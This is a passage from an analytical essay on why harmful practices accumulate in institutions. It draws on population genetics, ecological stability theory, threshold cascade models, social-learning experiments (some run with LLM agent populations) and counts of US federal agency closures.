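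### Which harms do the most damage

Severe harms rarely spread, because their carriers die or fail, and negligible harms do little damage even if they spread everywhere. *Biological Evolution and Statistical Physics* makes both points about mutations. Together they imply that harms of intermediate severity do the most damage in the long run.

Harmful mutations do the most expected lasting damage when their effects are just too small for selection to oppose. By a standard approximation, in a population of N that reproduces by copying, a single mutation that lowers fitness by a fraction s has a chance of about 2s/(e^(2Ns) − 1) of spreading to everyone by luck. The expected lasting damage is that chance multiplied by s, and it is greatest when s is about 0.8/N, or 0.008 per cent for N = 10,000. A mutation ten times weaker does about a quarter as much expected damage, and one ten times stronger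 does about a twenty-thousandth as much, because selection almost always removes it.

No single value of s is always the worst, however. The approximation treats mutations one at a time, but they can interfere with one another. *A little bit of sex prevents mutation accumulation even in apomictic polyploid plants* considers a population of 1,000 plants with more than one new harmful mutation per generation. By one formula, the ratchet in this population clicks fastest when each mutation reduces fitness by about 21 per cent.

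Institutions show a similar pattern. A rule that bankrupts every firm adopting it will not last a year, and a misprint in a form does no harm however long it stays. A mildly harmful practice, such as a weekly report that takes each employee an hour and that nobody reads, could last for decades.

The ratchet fits institutions less well, because people can repair or reverse their changes. Even in genetics, a later mutation may compensate for a harmful one, and *Metastability between the clicks of Muller's ratchet* (2020) notes that carriers may then be better adapted than individuals who never had the harmful mutation. *A small noise approximation for Muller's Ratchet* (2026) mentions versions of the model that allow such compensation. People also change institutions deliberately, whereas mutations arise regardless of their effects.

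People can also borrow good practices, which has an effect like that of sexual reproduction. *How often does the ratchet click?* (2007) explains that when parents' genes recombine, a badly damaged parent can have less damaged offspring. In the plant model, a recombination rate of 6 per cent is enough to restore the least-damaged class within one generation cycle. By analogy, a town with a bad building code can copy just one section of its neighbour's code.

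*Horizontal Gene Transfer Can Rescue Prokaryotes from Muller's Ratchet* finds that bacteria which take up genes from others can generally reverse a harmful mutation only before it has spread to the whole population, because afterwards there is usually no good copy left to take. This limit on borrowing matters for Hanson's fear that the world's cultures are merging into one. Abandoned institutional practices are easier to recover, since people can read about them in an archive or reinvent them, but they need some reason to suspect that the present practice is worse.

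The model also requires many copies of the same kind of institution. It might describe 10,000 shops or parish councils, but a country has only one constitution, with no less-damaged copies competing against it. The formula for the least-damaged class does not apply to such an institution, and whether damage accumulates depends almost entirely on whether people notice and repair it.

### Kondrashov's puzzle

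Sexual reproduction slows the ratchet, but very small harms can still accumulate. In *Contamination of the Genome by Very Slightly Deleterious Mutations*, Kondrashov (1995) asked why we have not "died 100 times over". Selection has almost no effect on a mutation that reduces fitness by less than about 1/(4Nₑ), where Nₑ is the effective population size, a measure of how strongly chance affects a population. Below that limit, the harmful version of a gene becomes about as common as the better one. In many vertebrates Nₑ is about 10,000, so the limit is a fitness loss of about 0.0025 per cent.

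One such mutation hardly matters, but the genome has about a billion sites where one could occur. Suppose that substitutions at 100 million of these sites have harmful effects below the limit, averaging one millionth each. The average individual then carries about 100 "lethal equivalents", each a set of mutations whose separate harmful effects add up to one death.

Mutations that selection does act on raise a related problem. *Mutation load under additive fitness effects* uses an estimate of 2.2 new harmful mutations per person per generation. If their effects are independent, average fitness is e^(−2.2), or about 0.11, and each woman would need to have about 18 children to keep the population steady. Human populations do not reproduce at that rate, so some assumption must be wrong.

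Harms may compound as they accumulate. Geneticists call this synergistic epistasis, meaning that several harmful mutations together reduce fitness by more than their separate effects would suggest. Each new mutation then reduces fitness more than the last, until the next one is harmful enough for selection to act against it. *Weak Negative and Positive Selection and the Drift Load at Splice Sites* offers this as a possible explanation for a difference between humans and fruit flies. At splice sites, where cells cut and rejoin copies of genes, selection is about a hundred times stronger in humans, and the effective human population is about a hundred times smaller. This would be expected if harmful mutations build up in each species until selection is just strong enough to act against the next one.

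The same reasoning is a problem for the claim that institutional harms accumulate unnoticed. That claim requires changes to interact and also to escape removal. But if interaction makes each new change more harmful, it also makes that change more likely to be removed.

Weak selection gives more protection when harms compound more steeply, because it acts earlier and after less damage. Suppose an office removes any new practice that wastes at least 5 hours a week. If the first bad practice wastes 0.1 hours, the second 0.2 and so on, the office removes the fiftieth, but the 49 already in place waste 122.5 hours. If the waste instead doubles with each practice, starting from 0.1 hours, the office removes the seventh, and the six before it waste only 6.3 hours. This does not hold if the practices do no harm until they reach a threshold, because the first one that anyone can detect may then be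 the one that causes the collapse.

Evidence from biology on whether harmful mutations compound is mixed. *Accelerated inbreeding depression suggests synergistic epistasis for deleterious mutations in Drosophila melanogaster* (Domínguez-García, García and colleagues, 2019) found signs of compounding in inbred fruit flies. In human DNA, harmful variants occur together less often than chance predicts, which could mean that people carrying several leave fewer descendants. But the same pattern can arise when mutations interfere with selection on one another, and *Negative linkage disequilibrium between amino acid changing variants reveals interference* favours that explanation.

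Kondrashov regarded compounding as one of several possible answers, and in an interview, Markina's *Why aren't we all extinct?* (2022), he says of the puzzle, "we do not know". Another possible answer he gives is soft selection, in which individuals compete for a fixed number of places and only have to be less damaged than their rivals, so every place is filled even if everyone carries a heavy load. This resembles Alchian's point that a firm only has to beat its actual competitors. It would explain why a society with many bad institutions survives, without implying that anything is removing those institutions.

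Kondrashov also describes an experiment from the 1990s on what happens when selection stops. He and his colleagues kept 100 pairs of fruit flies and bred from exactly one son and one daughter of each pair, so that every pair contributed equally to the next generation. Fitness fell by 2 to 3 per cent a generation and had more than halved after 30 generations. The researchers measured fitness by making the flies compete in very crowded conditions, and Kondrashov says that slight harms reduce it less in mild conditions. In a comfortable society, the full harm from bad practices may likewise go unnoticed until a war or a slump.

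Selection on whole organisms has the advantage of working without identifying the harmful parts. Kondrashov imagines flies that carry 1,000 harmful mutations on average and gain 10 more each generation. If the half with more than the average number do not breed, the average falls by about 20, which more than offsets the gain. Bankruptcy can work like this, since all of a failing firm's bad practices end with it, whether or not anyone has diagnosed them. A society that wants to avoid collapse has to find its harmful practices one by one, and compounding makes that harder because the total damage becomes obvious while each practice's contribution stays obscure.

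### The tyranny of small steps

People have their own limit below which they do not notice harm. *The Tyranny of Small Steps* (Haraldsson, Sverdrup and colleagues, 2005) models this with a protected area of fixed total size, divided into a core zone, a tolerance zone where small changes go unnoticed, and an encroached zone that is already lost. Overseers stop any proposed change bigger than the detection limit, but smaller changes go through and use up part of the tolerance zone. At the next review, the overseers restore the tolerance zone to its usual size by taking land from the core, which makes room for more small changes.

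The tolerance zone stays the same size, so every hectare encroached on ultimately comes from the core. The process works only if surveillance is lax, the area is finite, and people keep renewing the tolerance zone, using only land from the core. Encroachment must also be irreversible, because otherwise the overseers could replenish the tolerance zone by reclaiming lost land.

Haraldsson and colleagues apply the model to the Örby field, 520 hectares of Ice Age gravel that filters the drinking water of Helsingborg in southern Sweden. Urban development has taken about 70 hectares of it (13.5 per cent) since the 1950s. The city's planning office wanted to protect the field and reviewed its master plan about every four years, but the plan did not bind the separate housing office, which granted building permits day by day. For example, a farmer's children might get permission to build beside their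 father's house, and the border strip would then be measured from the new house instead of the old one. Health rules prevented the city from turning built-up land back into a filter.

A simulation of the years 1955 to 2005 produced a loss close to the real one. This is weaker evidence than Haraldsson and colleagues suggest when they call it a strong indication that the process is at work in Helsingborg. They set the tolerance zone at 1 per cent of the core, which they admit is arbitrary, and used the historical record in choosing how often encroachments succeed. If each step takes 1 per cent of the remaining core and succeeds in three years out of ten, the core loses about 14 per cent in 15 steps over 50 years. Many other explanations of steady building would fit the same curve.

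Their description of the two offices is more persuasive than the simulation, though they attribute the result to poor communication and deny that the offices had conflicting goals. But by their own account, the housing office had an incentive to grant applications because refusals led to slow and costly appeals. Some of their other examples fit the model badly. German rearmament between the world wars, for instance, was a deliberate policy, and other governments could see many of its steps.

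The Örby losses, like those of New England marshland, seem mainly additive. There is no sign that two new houses ruined more gravel together than they would have separately. The case therefore supports the condition that steps are too small to provoke resistance, but gives little support to the condition that the steps interact.

Unlike building on gravel, many institutional changes can be undone. A legislature can repeal an exemption, and a hospital can bring back a check that its staff have stopped doing. People also learn. When private contractors began bidding to build on the Örby field, the planning office noticed and stopped them, and in the best-fitting version of the simulation, encroachments succeed about half as often after the city creates its protection zone as before. Haraldsson and colleagues recommend more of this vigilance, especially over the state of the whole field. Comparing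 the field with its original boundary can catch a series of changes that would each pass a comparison with the previous year.

### May's stability condition

A system may also fail without any harmful parts, because of how the parts affect one another. In 1972 the ecologist Robert May showed this mathematically for large systems with random connections. *Stability criteria for complex ecosystems* (Allesina and Tang, 2011) sets out his result. The system has S parts, such as species, each of which would return to its normal level by itself after a disturbance. Any part affects any other with probability C, and the effect's strength is random, with mean zero and standard deviation σ, on a scale where each part's tendency to correct itself is 1. When S is large, the system is almost certainly stable if σ√(SC) is below 1 and almost certainly unstable if it is above 1.

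The square root appears because about SC others affect each part. Some push it up and others push it down, so their combined effect grows with the square root of their number. Once that effect exceeds the parts' tendency to correct themselves, a small disturbance grows instead of dying away.

With C = 0.1 and σ = 0.3, a system of 100 parts has a value of 0.95 and is stable, while one of 120 parts has a value of 1.04 and is unstable. The limit is about 111 parts. Each of the 20 added parts would be stable on its own, so this instability comes close to systemic harm. But it means only that the system will leave its present state, which people living under bad institutions might welcome.

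The limit depends heavily on the pattern of interactions, and interactions between institutions are not random. Allesina and Tang compared systems with the same typical interaction strength but different arrangements of signs. With σ = 0.5 and C = 0.1, a random system becomes unstable at 40 species. The limit rises to 304 if every interaction is between a predator and its prey, so that one gains and the other loses. It falls to 15 if the members of each pair either help or harm each other.

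Predators stabilise the system because more prey leads to more predators, which then reduce the number of prey. Auditors can have the same effect on a spending department, since overspending brings more audits, which then reduce overspending. A society with many such checks could safely become far more complex than May's formula suggests.

Interactions that help both sides can make a system less stable. In one of Allesina and Tang's simulations, a system with random interactions could have 72 species before it was more likely than not to be unstable, while a system with only mutually beneficial interactions could have just 23. Mutual help magnifies a disturbance in either direction. Banks that lend to each other all benefit in good times, but if one cuts its lending, the others may have to cut theirs. Mutual support among institutions therefore doesn't show that a system is stable, because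 that support can also spread a failure.

Economists have applied the condition to firms that buy from one another. Moran and Bouchaud (2019), in *May's Instability in Large Economies*, conjecture that competition repeatedly pushes an economy to the edge of instability. In one of their mechanisms, firms' pursuit of profit lowers average effective productivity until a crisis occurs. *Non-Equilibrium Economics* (2026), a review of such models, explains that these networks tend to become dysfunctional as they grow, as their firms become more different from one another, or as inputs become harder to substitute. If inputs are easy to substitute, a workable equilibrium exists for any network. Near the edge of instability, a small shock to one firm can set off an avalanche of defaults. The predicted distribution of firm sizes matches observation, but other mechanisms could also produce it.

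*Are large complex economic systems unstable?* (2010) gives the two main objections to May's result, that it considers only small disturbances around an equilibrium and that it assumes random connections. Institutions have usually grown gradually, and combinations that failed early no longer exist. The same paper acknowledges that large complex networks can evolve gradually but predicts that they will suffer frequent large fluctuations and extinctions. *Les Houches Lectures on Community Ecology* (2024) lists other changes to May's assumptions under which his limit no longer holds, including division into modules. People can create modules deliberately, for instance by separating ordinary banking from trading. Nobody has measured σ or C for the institutions of a whole society, so we can't use May's condition to determine whether any actual society is near the limit.

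### Threshold cascades

A harmful practice can also spread suddenly because people copy one another. Granovetter's *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978) defines a person's threshold for joining a riot as the proportion of the group who must join first. In one example, 100 people have thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99 other people. The person with threshold 0 starts the riot, the person with threshold 1 joins, and the riot grows until everyone has joined. If the person with threshold 1 had a threshold of 2 instead, the instigator would riot alone.

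The two crowds have almost the same average attitude, so an observer could not predict from the average which one will riot. The same could be true of an industry in which each firm will drop a safety check once enough of its rivals have. Two industries with nearly identical managers might end up with very different standards, and an inspector who looked only at the outcome might wrongly conclude that the managers in one were much more reckless.

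In Granovetter's model everyone can see the whole group. In Watts's *A simple model of global cascades on random networks* (2002), people respond only to their own contacts, and each person changes once a certain fraction of those contacts has changed. Watts shows that small shocks to a sparse network can set off large but rare cascades. If everyone's threshold is 18 per cent, someone with five contacts changes as soon as one of them does, because one in five is 20 per cent, but someone with six contacts does not, because one in six is only about 17 per cent.

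More connections can therefore make a system safer in this model, whereas in May's random systems they make it less stable. *Threshold Cascade Dynamics in Coevolving Networks* explains that large cascades from a few starting points occur only within a middle range of connectivity. With too few links, a change cannot reach most of the network, and with too many, one person who changes has little influence on anyone else. But dense connections give less protection once small changes have accumulated. For example, someone with 20 contacts and a threshold of 18 per cent will not change when three of them have changed, but will when a fourth does.

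For institutions, the least realistic assumption in Watts's model is that change is permanent. *Local cascades induced global contagion* describes a model in which anyone who has switched stays switched until the end. Firms that dropped a safety check can restore it after an accident, and a regulator can require all of them to do so at once, so no firm has to wait for its rivals. People who see a cascade coming can also change their thresholds by agreeing in advance not to follow. The same mechanism applies to good practices. If firms restore the check once enough others have, a few early reformers can start a cascade that removes the harm faster than a constant yearly removal rate would predict.

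## Experiments on copying, adding and removing

Modelers have to assume how strongly selection acts, but experimenters can set its strength. An ideal experiment would have two groups of people hand down the same practices, show only one group which practices work, and compare the results after many generations. Researchers have run an experiment close to this with a sorting puzzle.

### Learning with and without sight of success

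Thompson, van Opheusden and colleagues (2022), in *Complex cognitive algorithms preserved by selective social learning in experimental populations*, recruited 3,450 people online and gave each six images with a hidden order. Participants chose two images at a time to compare, and the two swapped places if they were out of order. Participants earned more for finding the order in fewer comparisons, so they needed a method for deciding what to compare next. They then described and demonstrated their method for the next generation of participants.

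The first of the 12 generations worked alone. Each later learner could have up to three teachers from a sample of eight of the 15 people in the previous generation. In ten populations, learners could see how well each possible teacher had scored, and in ten others they could not. The populations came in pairs that shared a first generation, so a lucky start can't explain a difference within a pair.

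Two methods, selection sort and gnome sort, became far more common than the rest. Selection sort compares the first image with each of the others, then the second with each later one, and so on. It makes the same 15 comparisons every time, always works, and scores 0.55 out of a theoretical maximum of 1. Gnome sort compares neighbouring images. When a pair swaps, the user keeps comparing the moved image with the one before it until there is no swap, then returns to where that sweep began. This sometimes takes only five comparisons, but the user has to remember a position and react to each result.

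| Condition | Mean score | Mean score, generations 9 to 12 | Dominant method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working alone | 0.33 | – | None |
| Teachers' success hidden | 0.40 | 0.43 | Selection sort, in 9 of 10 populations |
| Teachers' success visible | 0.49 | 0.51 | Gnome sort, in 8 of 10 populations |

Both kinds of population had the better method, gnome sort, available from the start. Of the 150 people who worked alone, 20 used it, an average of two in each first generation. In populations where success was hidden, selection sort, which was easier to teach, usually replaced it.

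Gnome sort was hard to pass on. Thompson and colleagues counted anyone scoring above 0.6 as a high performer, and 65 per cent of those who learned from a high performer did not become one. If only 35 per cent of learners pick up a method, each user needs to teach about three people to keep the number of users steady. In populations where scores were visible, the best teachers got those extra learners, and 85 per cent of high performers had learned from another high performer.

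In the last four generations, the two kinds of population differed by 0.08, or about 0.4 standard deviations, so many individuals in the worse group still outscored many in the better one. Populations that could not see success kept more than half of the improvement over working alone (0.10 out of 0.18). They settled on a reliable second-best method and kept using it, and their scores did not decline over time, as they would have if errors had accumulated.

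However, copying without selection did worse than practising alone. In a follow-up, people who practised alone for 52 trials, the equivalent of four generations, beat the populations with hidden scores but not those with visible ones. An organisation may therefore do worse if its staff learn by copying whoever sits nearby than if they work the job out for themselves.

### Stronger selection and longer chains

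*Lossy communication constrains iterated learning* (2025) simulates learners who pass on beliefs through a channel of limited capacity. It varies the strength of selection, which is how strongly learners favour teachers with high scores. Strong selection partly made up for poor communication, but below a capacity of about 2 on the model's scale, learners hardly progressed over the generations. Under strong selection, learning was fastest at an intermediate capacity, though it often stalled after a few generations. One possible reason is that when everyone copies the leader accurately, little variety remains to select from.

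The simulation assumes that learners know who is doing well, as does *A Neural Network model of Cultural Evolution* (2026). In that paper's simulations, individual failures became collective when agents shared correct and incorrect solutions indiscriminately, but the group overcame its members' limitations when agents learned more from those with correct solutions.

Selection can also favour strategies that harm the population as a whole. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026) describes an experimental design that could measure this. Its agents use strategies written by large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots, in games such as contributing to a common fund. Agent i compares its payoff πᵢ with that of a random agent j and copies j's type with probability 1/(1 + exp(−β(πⱼ − πᵢ))), where β is the strength of selection. With β = 0, it copies half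 the time regardless of payoff. With β = 10, it copies an agent that is doing better by 0.1 with a probability of 73 per cent, and one doing worse by 0.1 with a probability of 27 per cent. The design also records the whole population's welfare. Stronger selection might lower that welfare, because an agent can gain by letting others pay into the fund, and other agents would then be more likely to copy it.

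Other researchers have removed selection altogether by having language models play the telephone game, with each model passing on a message it received from the one before. *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game* (2024) tracked how the toxicity, positivity, difficulty and length of texts changed with repeated rewriting. Biases too small to matter in a single rewriting could grow along the chain and pull texts towards particular forms, and the pull was stronger for toxicity than for length. *LLM as a Broken Telephone* (2025) found that longer chains of translation distorted the message more. Because these changes have a direction, someone who measured the bias in one step could roughly predict where the chain would end up.

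The timing of changes may be harder to foresee. In a preliminary run of 50 generations, *Cultural evolution in populations of Large Language Models* (2024) found that a story stayed the same for some stretches and changed in bursts between them. Someone who compared two copies from one of the unchanged stretches would wrongly conclude that copying was faithful.

Chains improve when each learner can also test what it receives. *Language and Experience* (2025) ran ten generations of artificial learners on each of ten games, with each generation passing on only partial knowledge. Performance rose in every game that the first generation had not already mastered, though less steadily where one wrong move could block all further progress. Players who follow bad advice lose the game, but a model in the telephone game gets no such feedback when its version is worse. Feedback from results can evidently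 correct some copying errors even if nobody chooses between teachers.

### Overlooked removal

Someone who sees that a practice is failing may still not think of removing it. In *People systematically overlook subtractive changes*, Adams, Converse and colleagues (2021) examined 651 ideas for improvement and found that only 70 (11 per cent) involved taking something away. That figure alone does not show that people were mistaken, since adding may often be better.

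The experiments are more informative because they used tasks in which removing something was advantageous. Across eight of them, Adams and colleagues found that participants were less likely to identify an advantageous removal when the task did not prompt them to consider it, when they had one attempt instead of several, or when they had other demands on their attention. A reminder should have made little difference if people had already thought of removal and rejected it. They seem to search for additions first and stop when they find one that is good enough.

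Fillon, Souchet and Girandola (2022) repeated and extended the fourth of these studies in *People overlook subtractive change*. FORRT's *People systematically overlook subtractive changes*, an entry in a database of replications, classes the attempt as successful. It reports 1,155 ideas for adding something and 297 for removing something, so about 20 per cent of the ideas were for removal.

Such a habit could raise both terms in the formula a × L for the stock of harmful practices, because people would add more practices and remove fewer. But an addition can be a safeguard that limits an older harm. None of these studies measured how many additions caused harm.

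It is also uncertain how far the habit explains policy accumulation, which *When policies pile up* (Goltings, 2026) describes as governments' tendency to keep adding laws and programmes while rarely clearing out old ones. Officials may think of repeal at once but avoid it because the rule has defenders. *Addition Bias among Policymakers as Driver of Policy Accumulation*, by Lenz, Knill and Steinebach, describes a survey experiment that could help separate these explanations. It presents municipal and state officials with policy problems, reminds some of them that removal is possible, and varies the conflict around the issue and the capacity to carry out a policy. If forgetting is the cause, the reminder should make officials more likely to choose removal even on contentious issues, but if opposition is the cause, it should do so mainly where there is little conflict. The conference paper's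 abstract gives no sample size or effect, so it is not yet evidence that officials share the bias.

### Overturning a convention

Some practices survive because each person follows them only as long as everyone else does. Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018), in *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*, tested how many determined dissenters it takes to overturn one. They put 194 people into ten online groups of 20 to 30. In each round, random pairs of members each typed a name for a pictured face, gaining money if the names matched and losing it if they did not. Every group soon settled on one name. The researchers then added confederates who always used a different name.

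In five groups the confederates made up less than 25 per cent of the population, and on average 6 per cent of the other participants were using the new name at the end. In the other five groups they made up 25 to 31 per cent, and most of the other participants in each group adopted the new name. The largest minority to fail was 21 per cent and the smallest to succeed was 25 per cent, or five and six people in a group of 24.

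This is direct evidence of the kind of threshold that cascade models assume. Just below the threshold, it was hard to tell from the number of converts how close the convention was to falling. But the estimate comes from ten groups, and Centola and colleagues do not expect the threshold to be 25 per cent everywhere. In their model, it is lower for people with shorter memories. The two names were also equally good, so a minority of the same size could presumably establish a harmful convention as easily as remove one.

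Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, ran a similar game with populations of 24 agents, each population using one of four language models. Each agent could remember its last five rounds and chose a name from ten letters. All the populations settled on a shared name, but they favoured some names over others, even when agents with no history had shown no preference.

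The preference came from the way agents reacted to their experience. In one test with two names, M and Q, agents with a particular history of two failed rounds chose M 85 per cent of the time. Agents with the mirror-image history chose Q only 45 per cent of the time, though without a bias they would have chosen it equally often. As rounds accumulated, this difference decided which name the whole population adopted. Testing each agent only on its first move would have missed the bias. A systemic harm could escape notice in the same way, though the outcome here was harmless.

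It also took a larger minority to overturn the names that a population favoured, although these names were no better than the others. A convention's resistance to challenge is therefore poor evidence of its merit. Alchian made a similar point about age with his example of coin-tossers.

*Indirect tipping* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2026) reports that the threshold for a minority to change a convention depended on both the old convention and the new one. In one population, a minority of 3 per cent could move everyone from one word to another, but the reverse change needed more than 63 per cent. Some changes that no minority could bring about directly became possible through an intermediate convention. This supports the worry that a series of easy steps can lead a society somewhere it would have refused to go at once. However, fewer than 10 per cent of the two-step routes needed less total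 effort than the direct change, and such improvements were less common than if the same thresholds had been assigned to pairs of conventions at random.

Researchers dispute whether these populations really negotiate their conventions. Barrie and Törnberg argue in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage* (2025) that the models may recognise the game from their training data and reproduce the known outcome. The experimenters accept in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025) that training data could shape results, but maintain that dynamics which differ from model to model are emergent.

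In *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, Bin Tareaf (2026) tested this on 12 models, all small enough to run on one consumer graphics card. Ten formed conventions. When he showed each agent the names in a different order, seven of the eight models tested this way still agreed every time but took 1.5 to 2.6 times as long. Much of the original speed had therefore come from seeing the names in the same order, although some real coordination remained.

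Bin Tareaf found tipping points of 20, 30 or 40 per cent for seven models, and in two others no minority he tried could overturn the convention. None of these figures falls in the human range of 21 to 25 per cent, but each is only the smallest minority tested that succeeded at least half the time. If he tested in steps of ten points, a model listed at 30 per cent could have a true threshold of 25.

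His models also misused fines. In a game of contributing to a common fund, human groups contribute more when members can pay to fine one another. Giving the models the same option lowered final contributions in four of the nine for which he could make the comparison, and the models that spent most on fines tended to show the largest falls. Results from human groups are therefore a poor guide to whether a given sanction will remove harmful behaviour among AI agents.

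### What the laboratory leaves out

Thompson's participants learned their scores quickly, and the scores measured exactly what mattered. Few institutions provide such feedback. The populations with visible scores probably show close to the best results that choosing teachers can produce. Many social norms may spread more like the methods did in the populations where success was hidden.

Nobody in these experiments had a stake in the old method. A participant who gave up selection sort lost no job, and nobody could forbid the others to try gnome sort. Centola and colleagues acknowledge that emotional commitment to a convention could add resistance. When they gave the people in their model a bias towards the established convention, the minority needed to overturn it grew only slightly. But that bias was a mild preference spread across the population, which is different from opposition by an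 organised group with the power to block change.

*Predicting Social Tipping and Norm Change in Controlled Experiments* describes a design closer to the institutional case. Participants' preferences change gradually while the norm stays in place, as in policy drift, and each participant has to weigh the benefit of abandoning the norm against the pressure to conform. The design still covers only one norm at a time.

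Most of the populations in which people could not see who had succeeded ended up without gnome sort, but they lacked a good practice rather than accumulating harmful ones. The method they kept was safe, and because each person used one method at a time, two methods could not combine to do damage. Kondrashov's fruit flies are a closer parallel to the larger claim, because harmful mutations did build up in them. A comparable experiment with people would need a long procedure to which each generation could add steps or remove them. Some steps would have to do harm only in combination, and only some groups could be allowed to see the results.

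## How often governments and societies remove what fails

Researchers cannot set the strength of selection outside the laboratory, but they can count how often institutions disappear. Government agencies are the best-documented case because official handbooks list them each year. Researchers can use these counts to calculate L, the average life of an institution, in the formula a × L. The counts do not show whether harmful agencies close sooner than useful ones, which is much harder to measure.

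### How many agencies close

Political scientists long assumed that government agencies hardly ever die. Kaufman (1976), in *Are Government Organizations Immortal?*, tested this assumption by comparing the American federal agencies of 1923 with those of 1973. According to Boin, Kuipers and Steenbergen (2010), in *The Life and Death of Public Organizations*, 15 per cent of the 1923 agencies were gone by 1973.

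Lewis (2002), in *The Politics of Agency Termination*, got a very different answer. He followed federal agencies founded between 1946 and 1997, leaving out advisory, research and multilateral bodies, and found that 251 of 426 had closed by the end of the period. He gives this as 62 per cent, but his counts give 59 per cent, whether the total is 426 or the 423 agencies in his statistical models. The Wilson Quarterly's summary of his work, *Bureaucratic Deaths*, also gives 59 per cent.

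Carpenter and Lewis (2004), in *Political Learning from Rare Events*, later narrowed the list by dropping agencies designed to be temporary, two courts, and some bodies that had turned out to be advisory. Of the 398 that remained, 227 (57 per cent) had closed.

Kaufman's and Lewis's results differ mainly because they counted different agencies. Kaufman compared lists from two dates, so he missed every agency that was founded and closed between them, such as one that lasted from 1930 to 1950. He also looked only at agencies in executive departments, which may be unusually durable, and he admitted that his selection favoured continuity. Lewis's list includes short-lived agencies but none founded before 1946, and he warns against drawing direct conclusions from it about those older agencies.

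The 398 agencies existed for a combined 6,299 years, so about 3.6 per cent closed in a typical year. If that risk stayed constant, an agency would last 28 years on average. Kaufman's 15 per cent over fifty years comes to about 0.33 per cent a year, or an average life of about 300 years. A government that founded one harmful agency a year, and closed harmful agencies no sooner than others, would eventually have about 28 of them at the first rate and about 300 at the second.

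Companies disappear about twice as fast as post-war agencies. *The mortality of companies* examined more than 25,000 publicly traded North American firms between 1950 and 2009 and found that half of any group had gone after about a decade, or roughly 7 per cent a year. The risk was about the same at every age. But a firm can leave the stock market because a rival bought it for its good products, so this rate does not measure how fast failures disappear either.

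### What counts as a closure

Lewis counted an agency as closed if it disappeared with all its functions, or if its name, location and functions all changed. When Congress abolished the Interstate Commerce Commission in 1995, it gave the commission's remaining work to a new Surface Transportation Board. The commission had closed by Lewis's definition, though much of its work continued.

*Do innovative organisations survive longer than non-innovative organisations?* (Glor, 2013) collects counts of organisational deaths from several countries, and some of them depend almost entirely on the definition of a death. Guy Peters and Brian Hogwood recorded 2,245 changes to American federal bodies between 1933 and 1982. Outright terminations made up 14 per cent of these, and in another 49 per cent one organisation succeeded another. That gives about 310 deaths if only terminations count, or about 1,410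 if successions count too. In Norway, 24 ministries ended between 1947 and 2010, but only one simply disbanded, while the others merged, split or reorganised in some other way.

The colonial Province of Canada abolished all its departments in 1867. The new Dominion of Canada then recreated all but one with the same staff, and the remaining one went to the provinces.

| Agencies or departments counted | Share gone | Source |
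|---|---|---|
| US agencies existing in 1923, by 1973 | 15% | Kaufman |
| US agencies founded 1946–1997, by 1997 | 57% | Carpenter and Lewis |
| US agencies founded 1933–1936, by 2007 | 75% | Boin and colleagues |
| German federal agencies, 1949–2006 | 16% | Glor |
| Canadian federal departments, 1867–2010 | 73% | Glor |

These shares cover different periods, so they are not directly comparable, and yearly rates can also mislead. Glor divides the 57 per cent by the length of the whole period to get 1.12 per cent a year, but an agency founded in 1990 was at risk for only the last seven years. She also gives Kaufman's result as 27 per cent, apparently because Lewis reports it as 27 closures.

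The claim about accumulated harm depends on whether practices end, and an agency's closure is a poor guide to that. In 1996, when Republicans in Congress wanted to abolish the Department of Energy, its head, Hazel O'Leary, testified that the overwhelming majority of its programmes would continue anyway. She had an obvious interest in saying so, but researchers on both sides of the immortality debate agree that governments seldom give up a function once they have taken it on. The 57 per cent is therefore probably well above the share of practices that ended. These counts also miss cases where an agency survives but drops a bad practice.

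### Elections and failures

Changes in party control were among the main predictors of agency closure. Lewis found that an agency was about 67 per cent more likely to close in a given year if the president's party differed from that of the president in office when it was founded. The risk was about twice as high when one party held both the presidency and Congress. It more than tripled when an agency founded under one party's full control came under the full control of the other.

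This kind of selection can remove useful agencies as easily as harmful ones. Under President Eisenhower, the secretary of agriculture closed the Bureau of Agricultural Economics and moved its work elsewhere. The bureau's forecasts of cotton prices had annoyed members of Congress, and one of its surveys in Mississippi had angered Southern conservatives because it touched on race, but neither complaint shows that the bureau did its job badly.

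Lewis did not measure failure, so his results cannot show that it makes no difference. Failure would be hard to measure, because the parties disagree about what counts as failing and what to do about it. In the early 1950s both parties accepted that the Reconstruction Finance Corporation, a federal lender, had let outside influence affect its loans. Democrats wanted to put it under a single administrator, while Republicans wanted to abolish it.

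Carpenter and Lewis tried to explain how failure could lead to an agency's closure. In their model, a politician learns how good an agency is only from occasional scandals and blunders. Closing it costs money and is practically irreversible, so the politician waits for stronger evidence of failure than the cost alone would require. A new agency is safe at first because it has no record. The risk of closure then rises as scandals and blunders expose the bad agencies, and falls once most of those left have proved tolerable.

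The record roughly fits the model. An agency's risk of closure rose in its first years and later declined, although Carpenter and Lewis put the peak at five years in one passage and at twelve in another. They ruled out the steady decline with age that the older literature had predicted, and the pattern held when they allowed for changes of party control. But agencies whose running costs rise and then level off might produce a similar curve, and Carpenter and Lewis had no data to test that. They also did not test the model's most telling prediction, that closures should come soon after visible failures.

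Governments sometimes abolish institutions that fail. In 1989, for example, Congress abolished the Federal Home Loan Bank Board and divided its duties among other bodies, but only after many of the savings banks it regulated had collapsed.

Glor reports that Adam, Bauer and Knill found some statistical support in Germany for a link between the closure of federal agencies and a public perception that they had failed. They also linked closures to the end of an agency's function and the wish for efficiency. The link with perceived failure is closer to selection against harm than anything in the American data. But only 22 German agencies closed, while 140 were founded, and the public can overlook a slow harm or blame the wrong agency for it.

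The agencies of Franklin Roosevelt's first term complicate the account based on party control. Boin and colleagues traced 63 of them and found that 16 still existed in 2007. About half closed within twelve years, before Republicans regained either the presidency or Congress, and Democrats closed 83 per cent of all those that disappeared. Some of these were relief organisations, which were more likely to be closed after about five years, probably because the poverty and unemployment they dealt with had receded. Closing them was sensible, but they had finished their work rather than failed at it.

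Governments may close fewer agencies when they most need to save money. Carpenter and Lewis found that agencies were less likely to close when the federal deficit was large, perhaps because a closure involves severance pay, relocation and concessions to the agency's supporters before it saves anything. The estimated effect shrank, and in one model lost statistical significance, when they accounted for the number of new agencies founded each year.

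### Agencies that change before they have to

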